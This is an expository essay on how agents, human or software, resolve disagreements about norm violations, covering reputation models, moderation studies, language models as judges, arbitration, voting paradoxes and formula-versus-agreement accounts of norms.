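The results depend on players never talking to one another. Hilbe and colleagues cite experiments in which gossip aligned people's beliefs, and suggest that norms that fail under private assessment may succeed when members share and discuss what they know. Theorists understand the public case much better. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies all the norms that remain stable despite errors, but only for groups whose members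 share one public assessment. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) reports that public and private models can give very different results.

### Bringing verdicts back into line

The most direct remedy is a public institution. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models a board whose members each judge every agent. The board announces that an agent is good if enough members think so, and everyone else relies on the announcement.

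With error rates of 2 percent, a board of two usually produced as much cooperation as a larger one. Requiring both members' approval worked best under stern judging, but one member's approval was enough under scoring. This is because scoring unfairly condemns agents that punish cheats by refusing to cooperate with them, and a lenient board overlooks some of these refusals. In previous models with a single public judge, scoring generally could not support cooperation rates above 50 percent.

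A board removes disagreement, but it can still be wrong. If it misjudges an agent, everybody shares the mistake, although nobody attacks the agents that act on it. In the simulations, a group that relied on the board was also hard to disrupt, because a lone dissenter would refuse to help somebody the board had approved, and others would then refuse to help the dissenter. They would do so even if the dissenter was right. The model doesn't include a dishonest board, such as the host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiment that rejected every complaint against its own agents.

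Without an institution, an observer can try to take the donor's view, asking whether Ann thought Bob deserved help rather than whether he did. If all observers do this, an old disagreement about Bob no longer creates one about Ann, and in the simplified calculation agreement stays at 90.5 percent. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, simulated 100 agents and varied how often observers took the donor's view. Average cooperation rose from near zero to near 100 percent as they took it more often. Stern judging was the best norm when observers usually took the donor's view, but it did worse than scoring when they rarely did. The obvious weakness is that Ann can avoid helping by pretending to think badly of everyone.

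Graded reputations reduce the damage from any one error. In Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each agent gives every other agent a score from −5 to 5, adds or subtracts a point after each act it sees, and treats a score of zero or more as good. An agent with a score of 5 therefore still counts as good after five bad judgements in a row. With a 5 percent error rate, the same as in Hilbe and colleagues' study, players followed consistent standing, staying and L1 more than 80 percent of the time, and cooperation reached almost 90 percent. When the error rate doubled to 10 percent, cooperation under these norms was still about 85 percent.

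Adding grades didn't always help, because with a long scale it takes longer to notice that an agent has started to cheat. A very short scale could also do harm, as going from two grades to three cut the share of time that players followed consistent standing from 89 to 46 percent. Grades also couldn't fix the four norms that approve of cheats refusing to help each other, because those norms misjudge cheats even without errors.

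Finally, observers can look at more than one act before they judge. Suppose an agent always complies and each observer misreads 5 percent of its acts. The effect of a second look depends on how the observer combines the two:

| How an observer judges | Chance of condemning the agent | Chance that two observers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One act | 5% | 9.5% |
| Two acts, condemning if either looks bad | 9.75% | 17.6% |
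| Two acts, condemning only if both look bad | 0.25% | 0.5% |

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) call the last method "look twice, forgive once" in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*. With error rates of 2 percent, groups that settled on it cooperated in over 99.8 percent of interactions, under both scoring and stern judging. This figure presumably counts attempts to help, since some attempts failed by mistake. The strict version did worse than judging from a single act.

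With the lenient method, an agent that violates a norm half the time will pass about three-quarters of its assessments. Under stern judging, the method couldn't spread from a few agents in a group of cheats, so a group needs enough forgiving members at the start. Even when extra information carried no penalty, players generally didn't evolve to use all of it, and in most cases looking twice was enough.

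These numbers come from models in which all agents share the same idea of good conduct and errors are random. People may not keep reputations in any of these ways. Kobe University (2026) gives the same warning about the newer model in *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* and leaves the question to future experiments. The remedies also work mainly on disagreements about evidence, so looking twice at the same robot won't help two agents who define "enter" differently.

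### The same words in different communities

Online communities provide evidence about disagreements over how to interpret norms, because their members apply broad rules to millions of messages. In *Norm violation in online communities*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020) studied comments on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They distinguished generic norms, such as those against harassment and racial slurs, from norms specific to the site.

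Stack Overflow discourages comments like "Thanks, works perfectly" because they distract readers looking for technical information. In most other places, leaving out the thanks would be ruder. Of 3,221 comments posted on one day and gone within about two months, 12 percent expressed thanks, 2 percent apologised and 2 percent welcomed a newcomer. Another 84 percent fell into a category called "no longer needed". Some commenters may have deleted their own comments, so these figures don't show how many the moderators removed.

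For generic norms, Cheriyan and colleagues examined 19,872 comments that a program had flagged because they contained certain words or phrases. Human moderators then decided what to do:

| Outcome | Share of flagged comments |
|---|---|
| The comment disappeared for an unknown reason | 45% |
| A moderator deleted it | 28% |
| It stayed on the site | 18% |
| The author deleted it after a moderator's request | 9% |

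Among comments with a known outcome, about a third stayed up. This suggests that the program often applied the norms more strictly than the moderators did, which is unsurprising because it matches words without using context. For example, "rubbish" can describe a person's work or the contents of a variable. But the study compares the program with moderators and doesn't measure how often members or moderators disagreed with each other.

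A program can instead learn how a community interprets a norm from its members' decisions. *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (Thiago Freitas dos Santos, Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer, 2021) trains a classifier on Wikipedia edits to recognise vandalism, which different people may define differently. The system also shows the editor which features of an edit led to the verdict, such as vulgar words, so an editor who disagrees can contest something specific.

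If 60 percent of members consider a kind of edit vandalism and 40 percent don't, a classifier trained on their feedback to match the majority will label every such edit vandalism. Those labels will be right by the majority's standard, but they won't show how divided the community is. A program that reported the split could leave such edits to people and decide only the cases on which members usually agree.

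### Language models as judges

Language models can take context into account and apply norms that nobody has translated into keywords. In an early test, He and colleagues (2024) asked three models to find norm violations in 80 short household stories and compared their answers with the majority view of three people. GPT-4 came closest, but all three models are long out of date.

Ye and Steinhardt provide newer evidence on how often models agree with each other. Their two judges gave the same verdict on 81 to 89 percent of agents, though some of that agreement would have happened by chance. In the marketing setting, the more expensive judge flagged 38 percent of agents, and two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree on about 53 percent. In the fishing setting, it flagged 70 percent, and the same calculation gives 58 percent. The judges clearly agreed more often than they would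 by chance, but agreement between two models doesn't show that people would agree with either.

Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were general test questions, not disputes about norms, but the result is a reason for platforms not to treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation.

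When models disagree about whether a norm was broken, the right response depends on the cause. If one model overlooked a violation, the platform can trust the more accurate model. If they defined "deceptive" differently, the platform needs to decide what it means by the word. Asking each model to quote its evidence and state its definition would help show which of these happened.

### Giving reasons before a sanction

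Agents can avoid some unnecessary sanctions by asking for reasons first. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) illustrates this with software agents that decide whether to let their owners' phones ring.

Suppose that Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting:

1. Alice's agent has three rules that apply: answer urgent calls, answer family, and ignore calls in meetings. It gives the first two more weight together than the third, so it lets the phone ring.
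2. Charlie's agent is in the same meeting. It knows only that the phone rang, which broke its own rule about meetings. Without more information, it would sanction Alice.
3. Alice's agent gives its two rules about urgent calls and family as its reasons.
4. Charlie's agent has no rule about family, so it ignores that reason. But it does have a rule about urgent calls, and it weighs that rule against the one about meetings.
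5. If the rule about urgent calls has more weight, Charlie's agent accepts the explanation. Otherwise it sanctions Alice, and Alice's agent adjusts the weights of its rules.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated agents that moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, and phoned one another. Some agents followed fixed norms. Others learned norms from other agents' reactions, and some of these learners also gave reasons. The table shows the share of actions that the affected agents regarded as compliant.

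| Whose interests agents considered | Fixed norms | Learned norms, no reasons | Learned norms, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own | 27% | 49% | 68% |
| Everyone's equally | 27% | 56% | 89% |
| Only other agents' | 27% | 70% | 77% |

Giving reasons made the most difference when agents weighed everyone's interests equally. Selfish agents ended up with the same norms whether or not they gave reasons, because they didn't care how others reacted. Their explanations made others more tolerant without changing how they treated calls.

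The simulation probably overstates the power of explanations. Somebody in a library normally loses 1 point when a phone rings, but gains 1 point if they accept the explanation. A real library user might accept that a call was urgent and still have lost their concentration. This scoring helps explain why agents that considered everyone's interests and gave reasons settled on letting the phone ring for every call, including casual calls from strangers. The agents also gave their real reasons, whereas a dishonest agent could claim that every call was urgent.

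Still, the procedure separates two kinds of dispute. If Charlie's agent didn't know the call was urgent, the explanation supplies the missing evidence. If it knows and still thinks silence in meetings matters more, it disagrees with Alice about the standard, and repeating the explanation won't help.

### Milder responses to doubtful violations

An agent that isn't sure a norm was broken can express disapproval without imposing a penalty. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, tested this in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents and a norm that sick agents must stay out of public places. Agents judged one another's health by appearance, and a healthy agent looked sick 20 percent of the time. The sanction was forced quarantine, which could therefore fall on a healthy agent.

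In one version, agents responded only with sanctions. In two others, softer signals replaced about half of the sanctions. These signals were either direct messages warning of a possible penalty or hints such as behaving coldly.

| | No response | Sanctions only | Sanctions and messages | Sanctions and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy agents | 46% | 78% | 76% | 98% |
| Infected agents who stayed home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
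| Vaccinated agents | 82% | 37% | 35% | 94% |

Replacing half of the sanctions with warnings barely changed how many infected agents stayed home, so a group could use fewer harsh sanctions with little loss of compliance.

The much better results from hints are harder to explain. Hints only slightly increased the share of infected agents who stayed home, and much of the difference in health probably came from vaccination, which no norm required. In the program, a message only warned of a possible future penalty, while a hint combined a weaker warning with an immediate emotional penalty or reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that subtle disapproval works better than plain speech. Tzeng and colleagues also assumed that every signal was honest and that agents could interpret it, but real hints are easy to misunderstand, which can start a new dispute.

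### Arguments and arbitrators

When the two sides still disagree after exchanging reasons, formal argumentation can show which claims survive the objections to them. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard approach in 1995. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. A cautious judge accepts an argument only if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it.

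The dispute about the delivery robot might develop like this:

1. The manager argues that the robot crossed the floor too fast to have used the longer route. Nothing attacks this argument yet, so the judge accepts it.
2. The owner produces a log showing that the robot took the longer route. This defeats the manager's argument.
3. The manager shows that somebody edited the log after the complaint. This defeats the owner's argument, so the manager's first argument stands again.
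4. The owner shows that the edit changed only the file's name. The log is credible again, and the judge clears the robot.

The method shows each side what it must answer, and an agent can recheck the result when new evidence arrives. But it can't break every deadlock. If the manager argues that "enter" means putting any wheel over the threshold, and the owner argues that it means driving the whole robot over, each argument attacks the other. If nobody has anything to add, a cautious judge can't accept either.

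The two sides can then give the decision to an arbitrator, a third party whose verdict they agree in advance to follow. An arbitrator can choose a definition of "enter" even if neither side has the better argument. The verdict also gives bystanders a common reference point, so enforcing it doesn't look like a private attack.

Arbitration can also require little extra work. Suppose two independent observers judge every act, each with a 5 percent error rate, and call in a third, equally accurate observer only when they disagree. The third observer examines just 9.5 percent of acts, but the final error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.7 percent. In about a third of the remaining errors, the first two observers made the same mistake, so the third observer was not consulted.

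These savings depend on the arbitrator being independent. If the manager chooses an arbitrator who wants more work from the building, the owner has little reason to accept the verdict. To avoid this, the two sides in human arbitration often choose one arbitrator each, and those two choose a third.

### Voting on a verdict

A larger group can vote. If five independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right 84 percent of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three judges are right (30.9 percent), exactly four (36.0 percent), and all five (16.8 percent). The mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published this kind of argument for majority voting in 1785.

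The improvement disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, since the majority is then right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. If some shared clue makes all five vote alike in half of the cases, but they judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 77 percent of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because a forged log misled most of the judges who saw it, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time.

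Condorcet's argument also assumes that there is a right answer. This is reasonable when the judges disagree about where the robot went. When they disagree about whether two wheels count as "entering", a vote can settle what the group will do, but the 84 percent figure no longer has a clear meaning.

Even independent and competent judges can reach majority verdicts that contradict one another. Suppose that a robot broke the corridor norm if it entered the corridor and a test was running at the time. Three judges consider the case:

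| | Did the robot enter? | Was a test running? | Did it break the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. Most judges hold that the robot entered, most hold that a test was running, and most hold that the robot did not break a norm against entering during a test. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judges' opinions can always produce complete and consistent verdicts if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, treats all judges alike, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

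The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and deducing the verdict, or by voting only on the verdict. In this case, the first method convicts the robot and the second clears it. Suppose that each judge is right about each premise 70 percent of the time, with all errors independent:

| What really happened | Chance of conviction if they vote on the premises | Chance of conviction if they vote on the verdict |
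|---|---|---|
| The robot entered during a test | 61% | 49% |
| The robot entered, but no test was running | 17% | 11% |
| The robot did not enter, and no test was running | 5% | 2% |

Voting on the premises catches more violations but also convicts more innocent robots, so the better method depends partly on how much worse a false sanction is than a missed violation. Voting on the premises also gives the owner a reason for each part of the verdict. An owner who learns that two judges believed a test was running can produce the laboratory's schedule, but wouldn't know what to contest if told only that the vote was two to one. The group should choose its method before it hears the case, because a chair who already knows the judges' opinions could decide the outcome by choosing what they vote on.

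## Is a norm better modelled as a formula or as a process of agreement?

A group can vote on whether two wheels over a threshold count as "entering" a corridor, but people disagree about what such a vote does. On the formula view, the norm should already have covered the case, and the vote repairs a badly drafted definition. On the agreement view, no definition covers every case in advance, and the group's way of settling new cases is part of the norm. The view a designer accepts will determine whether they work on better definitions or better procedures for settling new cases.

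### What a formula can do

Suppose that an online marketplace, whose traders include people and software agents, bans spam. Its founders define spam as a message that advertises something, goes to people who didn't ask for it, and has at least 20 recipients. Temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, can express the ban in one line:

G ¬(ad ∧ unasked ∧ bulk)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A history violates the norm if at some moment somebody sends a message with all three properties.

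This formula doesn't identify the offender or the penalty. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) specifies both using two kinds of rule, like those in the program that fined passengers without tickets. For the spam ban, spam(a) → V(n, a) means that agent a violates norm n by sending spam, and V(n, a) → suspended(a) means that the violation leads to suspension.

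Anybody can work out that a message to 19 strangers is lawful, so traders know what they may do. A program can check every message and search for conflicts between norms before a trader faces one. Suppose a second rule requires sellers to tell all their buyers about any replacement for a dangerous product. If such a notice counts as an advertisement, a seller with 20 buyers who didn't ask for it cannot obey both rules, and a program can detect this from the formulas alone.

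One way to resolve a conflict is to rank the norms or the authorities that issue them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, retell an example by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. A king, Rex, appoints a Minister who can make laws but cannot override the king's. Rex permits hunting on Saturdays. The Minister then bans hunting all week, but the ban has no effect on Saturdays. The example also shows why a system needs explicit permissions. If Rex had made no law about hunting on Saturdays, the Minister's ban would have applied then too.

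### Duties that arise from violations

A harder puzzle concerns norms that apply only after somebody has broken another norm. Every duty to punish is of this kind. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give a simple example about a dog and a warning sign. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes Op for "it ought to be that p". Let d mean that there is a dog and s that there is a sign:

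1. O¬d: there ought to be no dog.
2. O(¬d → ¬s): it ought to be that, if there is no dog, there is no sign.
3. d → Os: if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.
4. d: there is a dog.

These four statements are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, even though they seem reasonable together. Lines 1 and 2 imply that there ought to be no sign, lines 3 and 4 imply that there ought to be one, and the logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations. Rewriting line 3 as O(d → s) removes the contradiction, but the line then follows from line 1 and adds nothing. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the original version of this puzzle in 1963.

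Logicians responded by making obligations conditional and ranking possible situations from better to worse. O(s | d) means that the best situations with a dog also have a sign. Suppose that having neither a dog nor a sign is best, a dog with a sign is worse, and a dog without a sign is worse still. Then there ought to be no dog, but if there is one, there ought to be a sign. The two obligations don't conflict, because the second depends only on how situations with a dog are ranked.

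According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, some researchers think this problem no longer needs work, although new variations still appear. Their list of 15 challenges for deontic logic also includes conflicts between norms, the revision of a set of norms, and the merging of two sets. The formula view can therefore allow norms to change. It holds that a formula can state what the norms require at any given time.

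### Expectations in place of rules

Many norms work without anyone having written them down. *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, tries to explain how. It argues that people follow a convention because each expects the others to follow it and prefers to do the same if they do. For example, drivers don't much care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same side.

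Explicit agreement can create these expectations, but so can precedent. Suppose you and I are cut off during a telephone call, and one of us needs to call back while the other waits. If you called back last time and it worked, we may both expect you to do so again.

But precedents can be ambiguous. Lewis imagines that yesterday I called you, we were cut off, and I called back. Today you call me and we are cut off again. Yesterday's solution fits both "I call back" and "the original caller calls back", but today I should call under the first rule and you should call under the second. More precedents can help if the original caller, whoever that was, called back in all of them. Lewis points out that any new case resembles the old ones in countless ways, so precedents are useful only because people tend to notice the same resemblances.

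Lewis's theory covers cases where people's interests largely coincide. A spammer, by contrast, gains by breaking the norm while others keep it. Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines social norms for situations that mix conflict with a chance of joint gain. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

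- they expect enough others to follow it;
- they believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and may sanction them if they don't.

Some people need the possibility of a sanction to follow a norm, while for others the expectation is enough. Bicchieri shows how such preferences change a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about these payoffs will defect whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best and being the only cooperator least, so it will cooperate if it expects cooperation and defect if it expects defection. Two such players face a coordination problem like Lewis's, and the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

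On this account, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it because the conditions for following it are not met. It can also survive when hardly anyone supports it. In one study in Oregon in the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri calls it pluralistic ignorance when people wrongly believe that their private views differ from everyone else's. People in such a group have matching expectations, but they don't agree that the norm is good.

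### Agreeing on what to punish

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, explain why people need a shared way to classify acts when they punish wrongdoers themselves. In their model, a seller trades repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something other than what a buyer expected. No court can force the seller to pay compensation, but the buyers can refuse to trade for a round.

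Suppose the price is 10, an honest delivery costs the seller 6, and money in the next round is worth 90 percent as much as money now. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only the victim boycotts the next round, the seller loses a profit of 4, worth 3.6 now, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses a profit of 8, worth 7.2 now, and cheating doesn't pay.

Each buyer has its own view of what counts as a bad delivery. One may care about packaging and the other about dates, and neither can predict the other's judgements. Hadfield and Weingast propose that the buyers rely on a third party, such as a merchants' guild or a group of village elders, that publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not. A buyer joins a boycott over a wrong to the other buyer because joining maintains the expectation that the two will boycott together, and that expectation protects the joining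 buyer too.

The public classification doesn't have to match a buyer's own reading closely. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to a buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat in 20 percent of deals. Without deterrence, the buyer makes an average profit of 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 per round. If a share r of the deliveries that the buyer considers wrongful are also wrongful under the public classification, successful deterrence raises the profit to 2 + 3r. Joining a boycott costs the buyer one round's profit of 2, and the later gains are worth 27r. The buyer should therefore join if r is more than about 7 percent.

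The buyer that starts the boycott takes a bigger risk, because it sits out two rounds without knowing whether the other buyer will join. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will join, it needs r to be at least 31 percent.

These low figures depend on buyers being patient and on boycotts always working when both buyers take part. Hadfield and Weingast also leave out the opposite mistake, where the public classification condemns a delivery that satisfied the buyer. Still, the calculation shows why an agent may accept a verdict it disagrees with. A shared standard can be worth much more to the agent than a private one that nobody else will enforce, even if the agent often thinks the shared standard gives the wrong verdict.

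The classification has to be clear. If one buyer fails to boycott after an obvious wrong, the other concludes that its partner has stopped accepting the shared standard, and cooperation ends. If the delivery was ambiguous, the other buyer can't tell whether its partner has abandoned the standard or applied it differently. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that such a system can tolerate only limited ambiguity. They argue that it needs a single arbiter to fill gaps in the rules, which may explain why legal systems usually have one supreme court.

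### Negotiating and contesting norms

The buyers in this model choose whether to accept a standard, but they don't write it. Boella and van der Torre let agents negotiate the norm itself. The agents first agree on a goal, then on who must do what and on the sanctions for failing to do it. In one example, three agents negotiate how to divide five tasks:

1. Agent 1 proposes to do task 1, with agent 2 doing task 2 and agent 3 doing tasks 3, 4 and 5.
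2. Agent 2 accepts, but agent 3 rejects the proposal.
3. Agent 2 proposes to do tasks 2 and 3 itself, leaving tasks 4 and 5 for agent 3.
4. Agents 3 and 1 accept, so the new division comes into force.

An agent has reason to accept a norm if the norm satisfies a desire that would otherwise go unmet, and if every other agent would choose to comply when the rest do. *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games* (Boella, Caire and van der Torre, 2008) turns the steps of reaching agreement into a communication protocol, in which agents state their goals and abilities before they propose, accept or reject anything.

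This kind of negotiation ends with a formula. Boella and van der Torre assume that violations and sanctions then follow directly from what agents do, so nobody has to decide whether a half-finished task counts as done. Their model explains where a norm comes from but not how agents apply it to a doubtful case.

In *The Dual Quality of Norms and Governance beyond the State*, the political scientist Antje Wiener (2007) criticises two common accounts of international norms. In one, states follow a norm because it is appropriate for a state of their kind. In the other, negotiators argue about which norms are valid, but the meaning stays fixed once they agree. Wiener argues that people interpret a norm through their own experience, so its meaning can change when it moves from an international meeting to a national parliament. For example, the death penalty seems legitimate in some democracies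 but not in others.

Norms have what Wiener calls a dual quality. They are stable enough to guide behavior for a time, but people continue to reshape them. Wiener expects more disputes over what norms mean when there is a crisis, when rules extend beyond the communities that made them, and when social practices change. These disputes can cause conflict, but Wiener considers them necessary for legitimacy, because people should be able to challenge the rules that bind them. The argument is theoretical and gives no data on how often such disputes happen or how they end.

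Software agents can face the same problem with much simpler words. In Vouros (2015), *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, agents must schedule joint tasks although they use different names for the same time periods. A team member might call two periods P₁ and P₂, while the coordinator calls them X₁ and X₂. They have to agree on which names match as well as when to meet. If P₁ is really X₂ but they agree it is X₁, they will turn up at different times and receive a very low payoff.

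In Vouros's sense, an arrangement becomes a norm when all agents in the same pair of roles adopt it. These norms are conventions, not duties backed by a threat of punishment. The two agents in the example can agree completely about what their words mean and still fail, because what they agreed on doesn't match the world.

Other researchers let agents vote on norms. Grossi and colleagues describe a program that detects a pattern in agents' behavior and proposes making it a norm, which the agents then accept or reject. If agents often violate a norm, the program can call a vote on changing or repealing it. Régis Riveret and colleagues have studied a similar idea, in which agents learn from experience how to behave and then vote on whether to make what they have learned binding.

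### A minimal model of agreement

None of these authors offers a model of agreement that can be compared directly with a formula, but it is possible to combine their ideas into one. The following synthesis has three parts:

- **Readings.** Each agent i has a reading Rᵢ, which sorts acts into permitted and forbidden.
- **A record.** The record H lists the verdicts that the group has reached so far, with its reasons.
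- **A procedure.** Given a disputed act x, the procedure takes the agents' readings and the record and returns a verdict v and an updated record H′:

(x, R₁, …, Rₙ, H) → (v, H′)

Agents then revise their readings to fit the updated record. The procedure might be a vote, an arbitrator's decision or a negotiation.

At any time, each act falls into one of three groups, depending on the record. An act is settled as forbidden if every reasonable reading that fits the record forbids it, settled as permitted if every such reading permits it, and open otherwise. These groups resemble a monitor's three outputs, "violated", "obeyed" and "undefined", except that an act can be open even when everybody knows exactly what happened.

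The word "reasonable" matters because, as Lewis's point about precedents shows, without some limit on which resemblances count, a reading could fit every past verdict and still give any answer about the next case. The model relies on agents having a similar sense of which readings are far-fetched.

A formula is a special case of this model, in which only one reading fits the record and no procedure can change the record.

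### One new message in both models

Suppose a trader on the marketplace uses a language model to write to 500 strangers who have asked public questions about bicycle repair. Each message is different, goes to one person, gives a useful answer, and ends with a link to the trader's shop.

The founders' formula immediately classes the trader as compliant, because each message has one recipient and so none is "bulk". The marketplace could amend the formula to count all the advertisements a trader sends in a day. The trader might then spread the messages over 30 accounts, and the marketplace would have to amend the formula again.

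In the agreement model, the record contains two earlier verdicts, and three readings fit both:

| Message | Reading 1: the same text sent to many strangers | Reading 2: advertising that nobody asked for | Reading 3: messages that waste people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advertisement copied to 500 strangers (earlier verdict: spam) | Spam | Spam | Spam |
| One question to one stranger (earlier verdict: not spam) | Not spam | Not spam | Not spam |
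| 500 different useful answers, each with a sales link | Not spam | Spam | Not spam |

Whether the new messages are spam is still open, so the marketplace starts its procedure. The trader argues that the answers helped people. Some recipients reply that they will stop asking questions in public if every question attracts a salesperson. Suppose a panel finds the recipients' argument convincing and rules that the messages were spam. Of the three readings, only "advertising that nobody asked for" still fits the record, and traders who held either of the other two have to revise their reading.

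The verdict covers this kind of message but not every later one. For example, if a charity sends 500 personal appeals for donations, traders may disagree about whether the appeals are advertisements.

The two models differ most over the trader's first 500 messages. Under the formula, the trader complied and any amendment creates a new norm, whereas under the agreement model, the existing norm had not yet settled whether those messages were a violation. The formula gives a clear answer only because "at least 20 recipients" happened to exclude a case that nobody had considered when writing it.

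### Does the case for agreement succeed?

The argument for the agreement view has four premises:

1. The words of a norm leave some cases open.
2. Somebody has to judge whether a word applies to a case.
3. Enforcement needs verdicts that agents share.
4. Norms change.

It concludes that a norm is a continuing process of agreement rather than a formula.

The bicycle messages support the claim that words leave cases open, but some norms leave many more open than others. A limit of 60 miles per hour leaves very few, while "spam", "deceptive" and "proper feedback" leave many, and agents that can write almost anything will keep producing new ones. A designer can replace a vague word with a precise definition, as the founders did. This makes the answers predictable, but the group won't want some of them.

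The formula could instead forbid any message that is "spam" and leave the word undefined. It would then not need revising when new kinds of message appear, but it would no longer determine which histories violate the norm.

**Judgement.** Somebody or something must connect the formula's words to the world, but this step doesn't have to involve agreement. The marketplace could train a classifier, freeze it, and declare a message spam whenever it scores above 0.8. The classifier would sort every possible message in advance, even if traders might dislike the results, so it would work as a very long formula. The need for judgement shows that a formula is incomplete without a way to apply its words, but it takes a further argument to show that the agents must agree on that way.

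Hadfield and Weingast's model supports treating a norm as a process of agreement when a group's members do the punishing, because they have to agree on what counts as a violation. If one of the model's two buyers considers a delivery wrongful and the other doesn't, their boycott of the seller fails. The argument is much weaker when a single powerful enforcer can act alone. A marketplace that can suspend any account doesn't need its traders to agree with its verdicts, though it may lose them if they disagree too often.

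Even agents that punish one another can coordinate if they accept the same source of verdicts. They don't have to agree on what the norm means or take part in interpreting it. A merchants' guild with a fixed rulebook could coordinate them, as long as the rulebook covered the cases that came up.

Formulas can model norms that change, because a group can replace one formula with another, as a programmer replaces one version of a program with the next. Defenders of the formula view can also write the process of change in logic, as Boella and van der Torre do for negotiation. Their rules specify whose turn it is, which proposals an agent may make, and when the negotiation ends.

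This reply shows that both models can be formal, but a formula for a norm specifies something different from a formula for a procedure. The spam formula determines which messages are forbidden, while the negotiation rules determine which agreements are valid. Many different agreements could be valid, so predicting the result also requires knowing what the agents want. Boella and van der Torre work backwards from the end of the negotiation to find each agent's best move. This requires a limit on the length of the talks and usually assumes that every agent knows the others' desires.

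The four premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the agreement view. They show that a formula alone doesn't explain how a norm gets its meaning, handles new cases or changes, but a formula could still be a good description of what the norm requires today.

### The procedure's own problems

Even the weaker conclusion gives an important role to the procedure, which has problems of its own.

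A procedure needs norms about who may take part and what counts as a decision. If those norms also depend on agreement, the group seems to need another procedure to interpret them, and so on without end. Lewis faced a similar objection from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that people could not have created language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to make one. Lewis answered that shared expectations can grow out of precedent, without an earlier agreement. Traders may likewise accept a panel's rulings because everyone has accepted its earlier rulings.

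This stops the regress in practice, but it doesn't protect the group from disputes about the procedure itself. If two panels both claim to be the legitimate one, neither can settle the matter by issuing a ruling. The philosopher James Tully, whom Wiener quotes, accepts that rules must govern democratic procedures but insists that those rules "must also be open to democratic amendment". A group can meet both requirements by changing its procedures only through the procedures in force at the time, and less often than it changes ordinary norms.

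The bicycle trader's more immediate complaint is that nobody had ruled out its messages when it sent them, so suspending it would punish it for breaking a rule it could not have known. As Hadfield and Weingast note, a seller cannot adapt its behavior to a rule that becomes available only after the seller has acted.

The marketplace could apply new rulings only to later messages, but traders could then exploit each new trick once. If a trick takes 30 units of effort to invent and earns 100 before the panel rules against it, a spammer would gain 70 units each time. The marketplace could instead take back the 100 without adding a penalty, which would leave the spammer 30 units worse off. Grossi and colleagues describe this kind of enforcement. In their example, a tax authority checks three years after somebody leaves the country whether the person has really gone, and reverses the tax consequences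 if not.

Traders could also ask for a ruling before they act. But Hadfield and Weingast point out that these requests take resources to handle and may force a trader to reveal private plans. A trader with an honest new idea might not want to describe it to a panel that includes its competitors.

Another objection is that majorities make mistakes. If the group's verdict is what makes an act a violation, a false sanction is impossible by definition. A plausible agreement view has to avoid this. In the minimal model, a verdict can be wrong about the facts, for example if a different trader sent the messages. It can also contradict the record, if the panel condemns an act that earlier verdicts had settled as permitted. A verdict creates the answer only in an open case, and even then people can criticise it as unfair.

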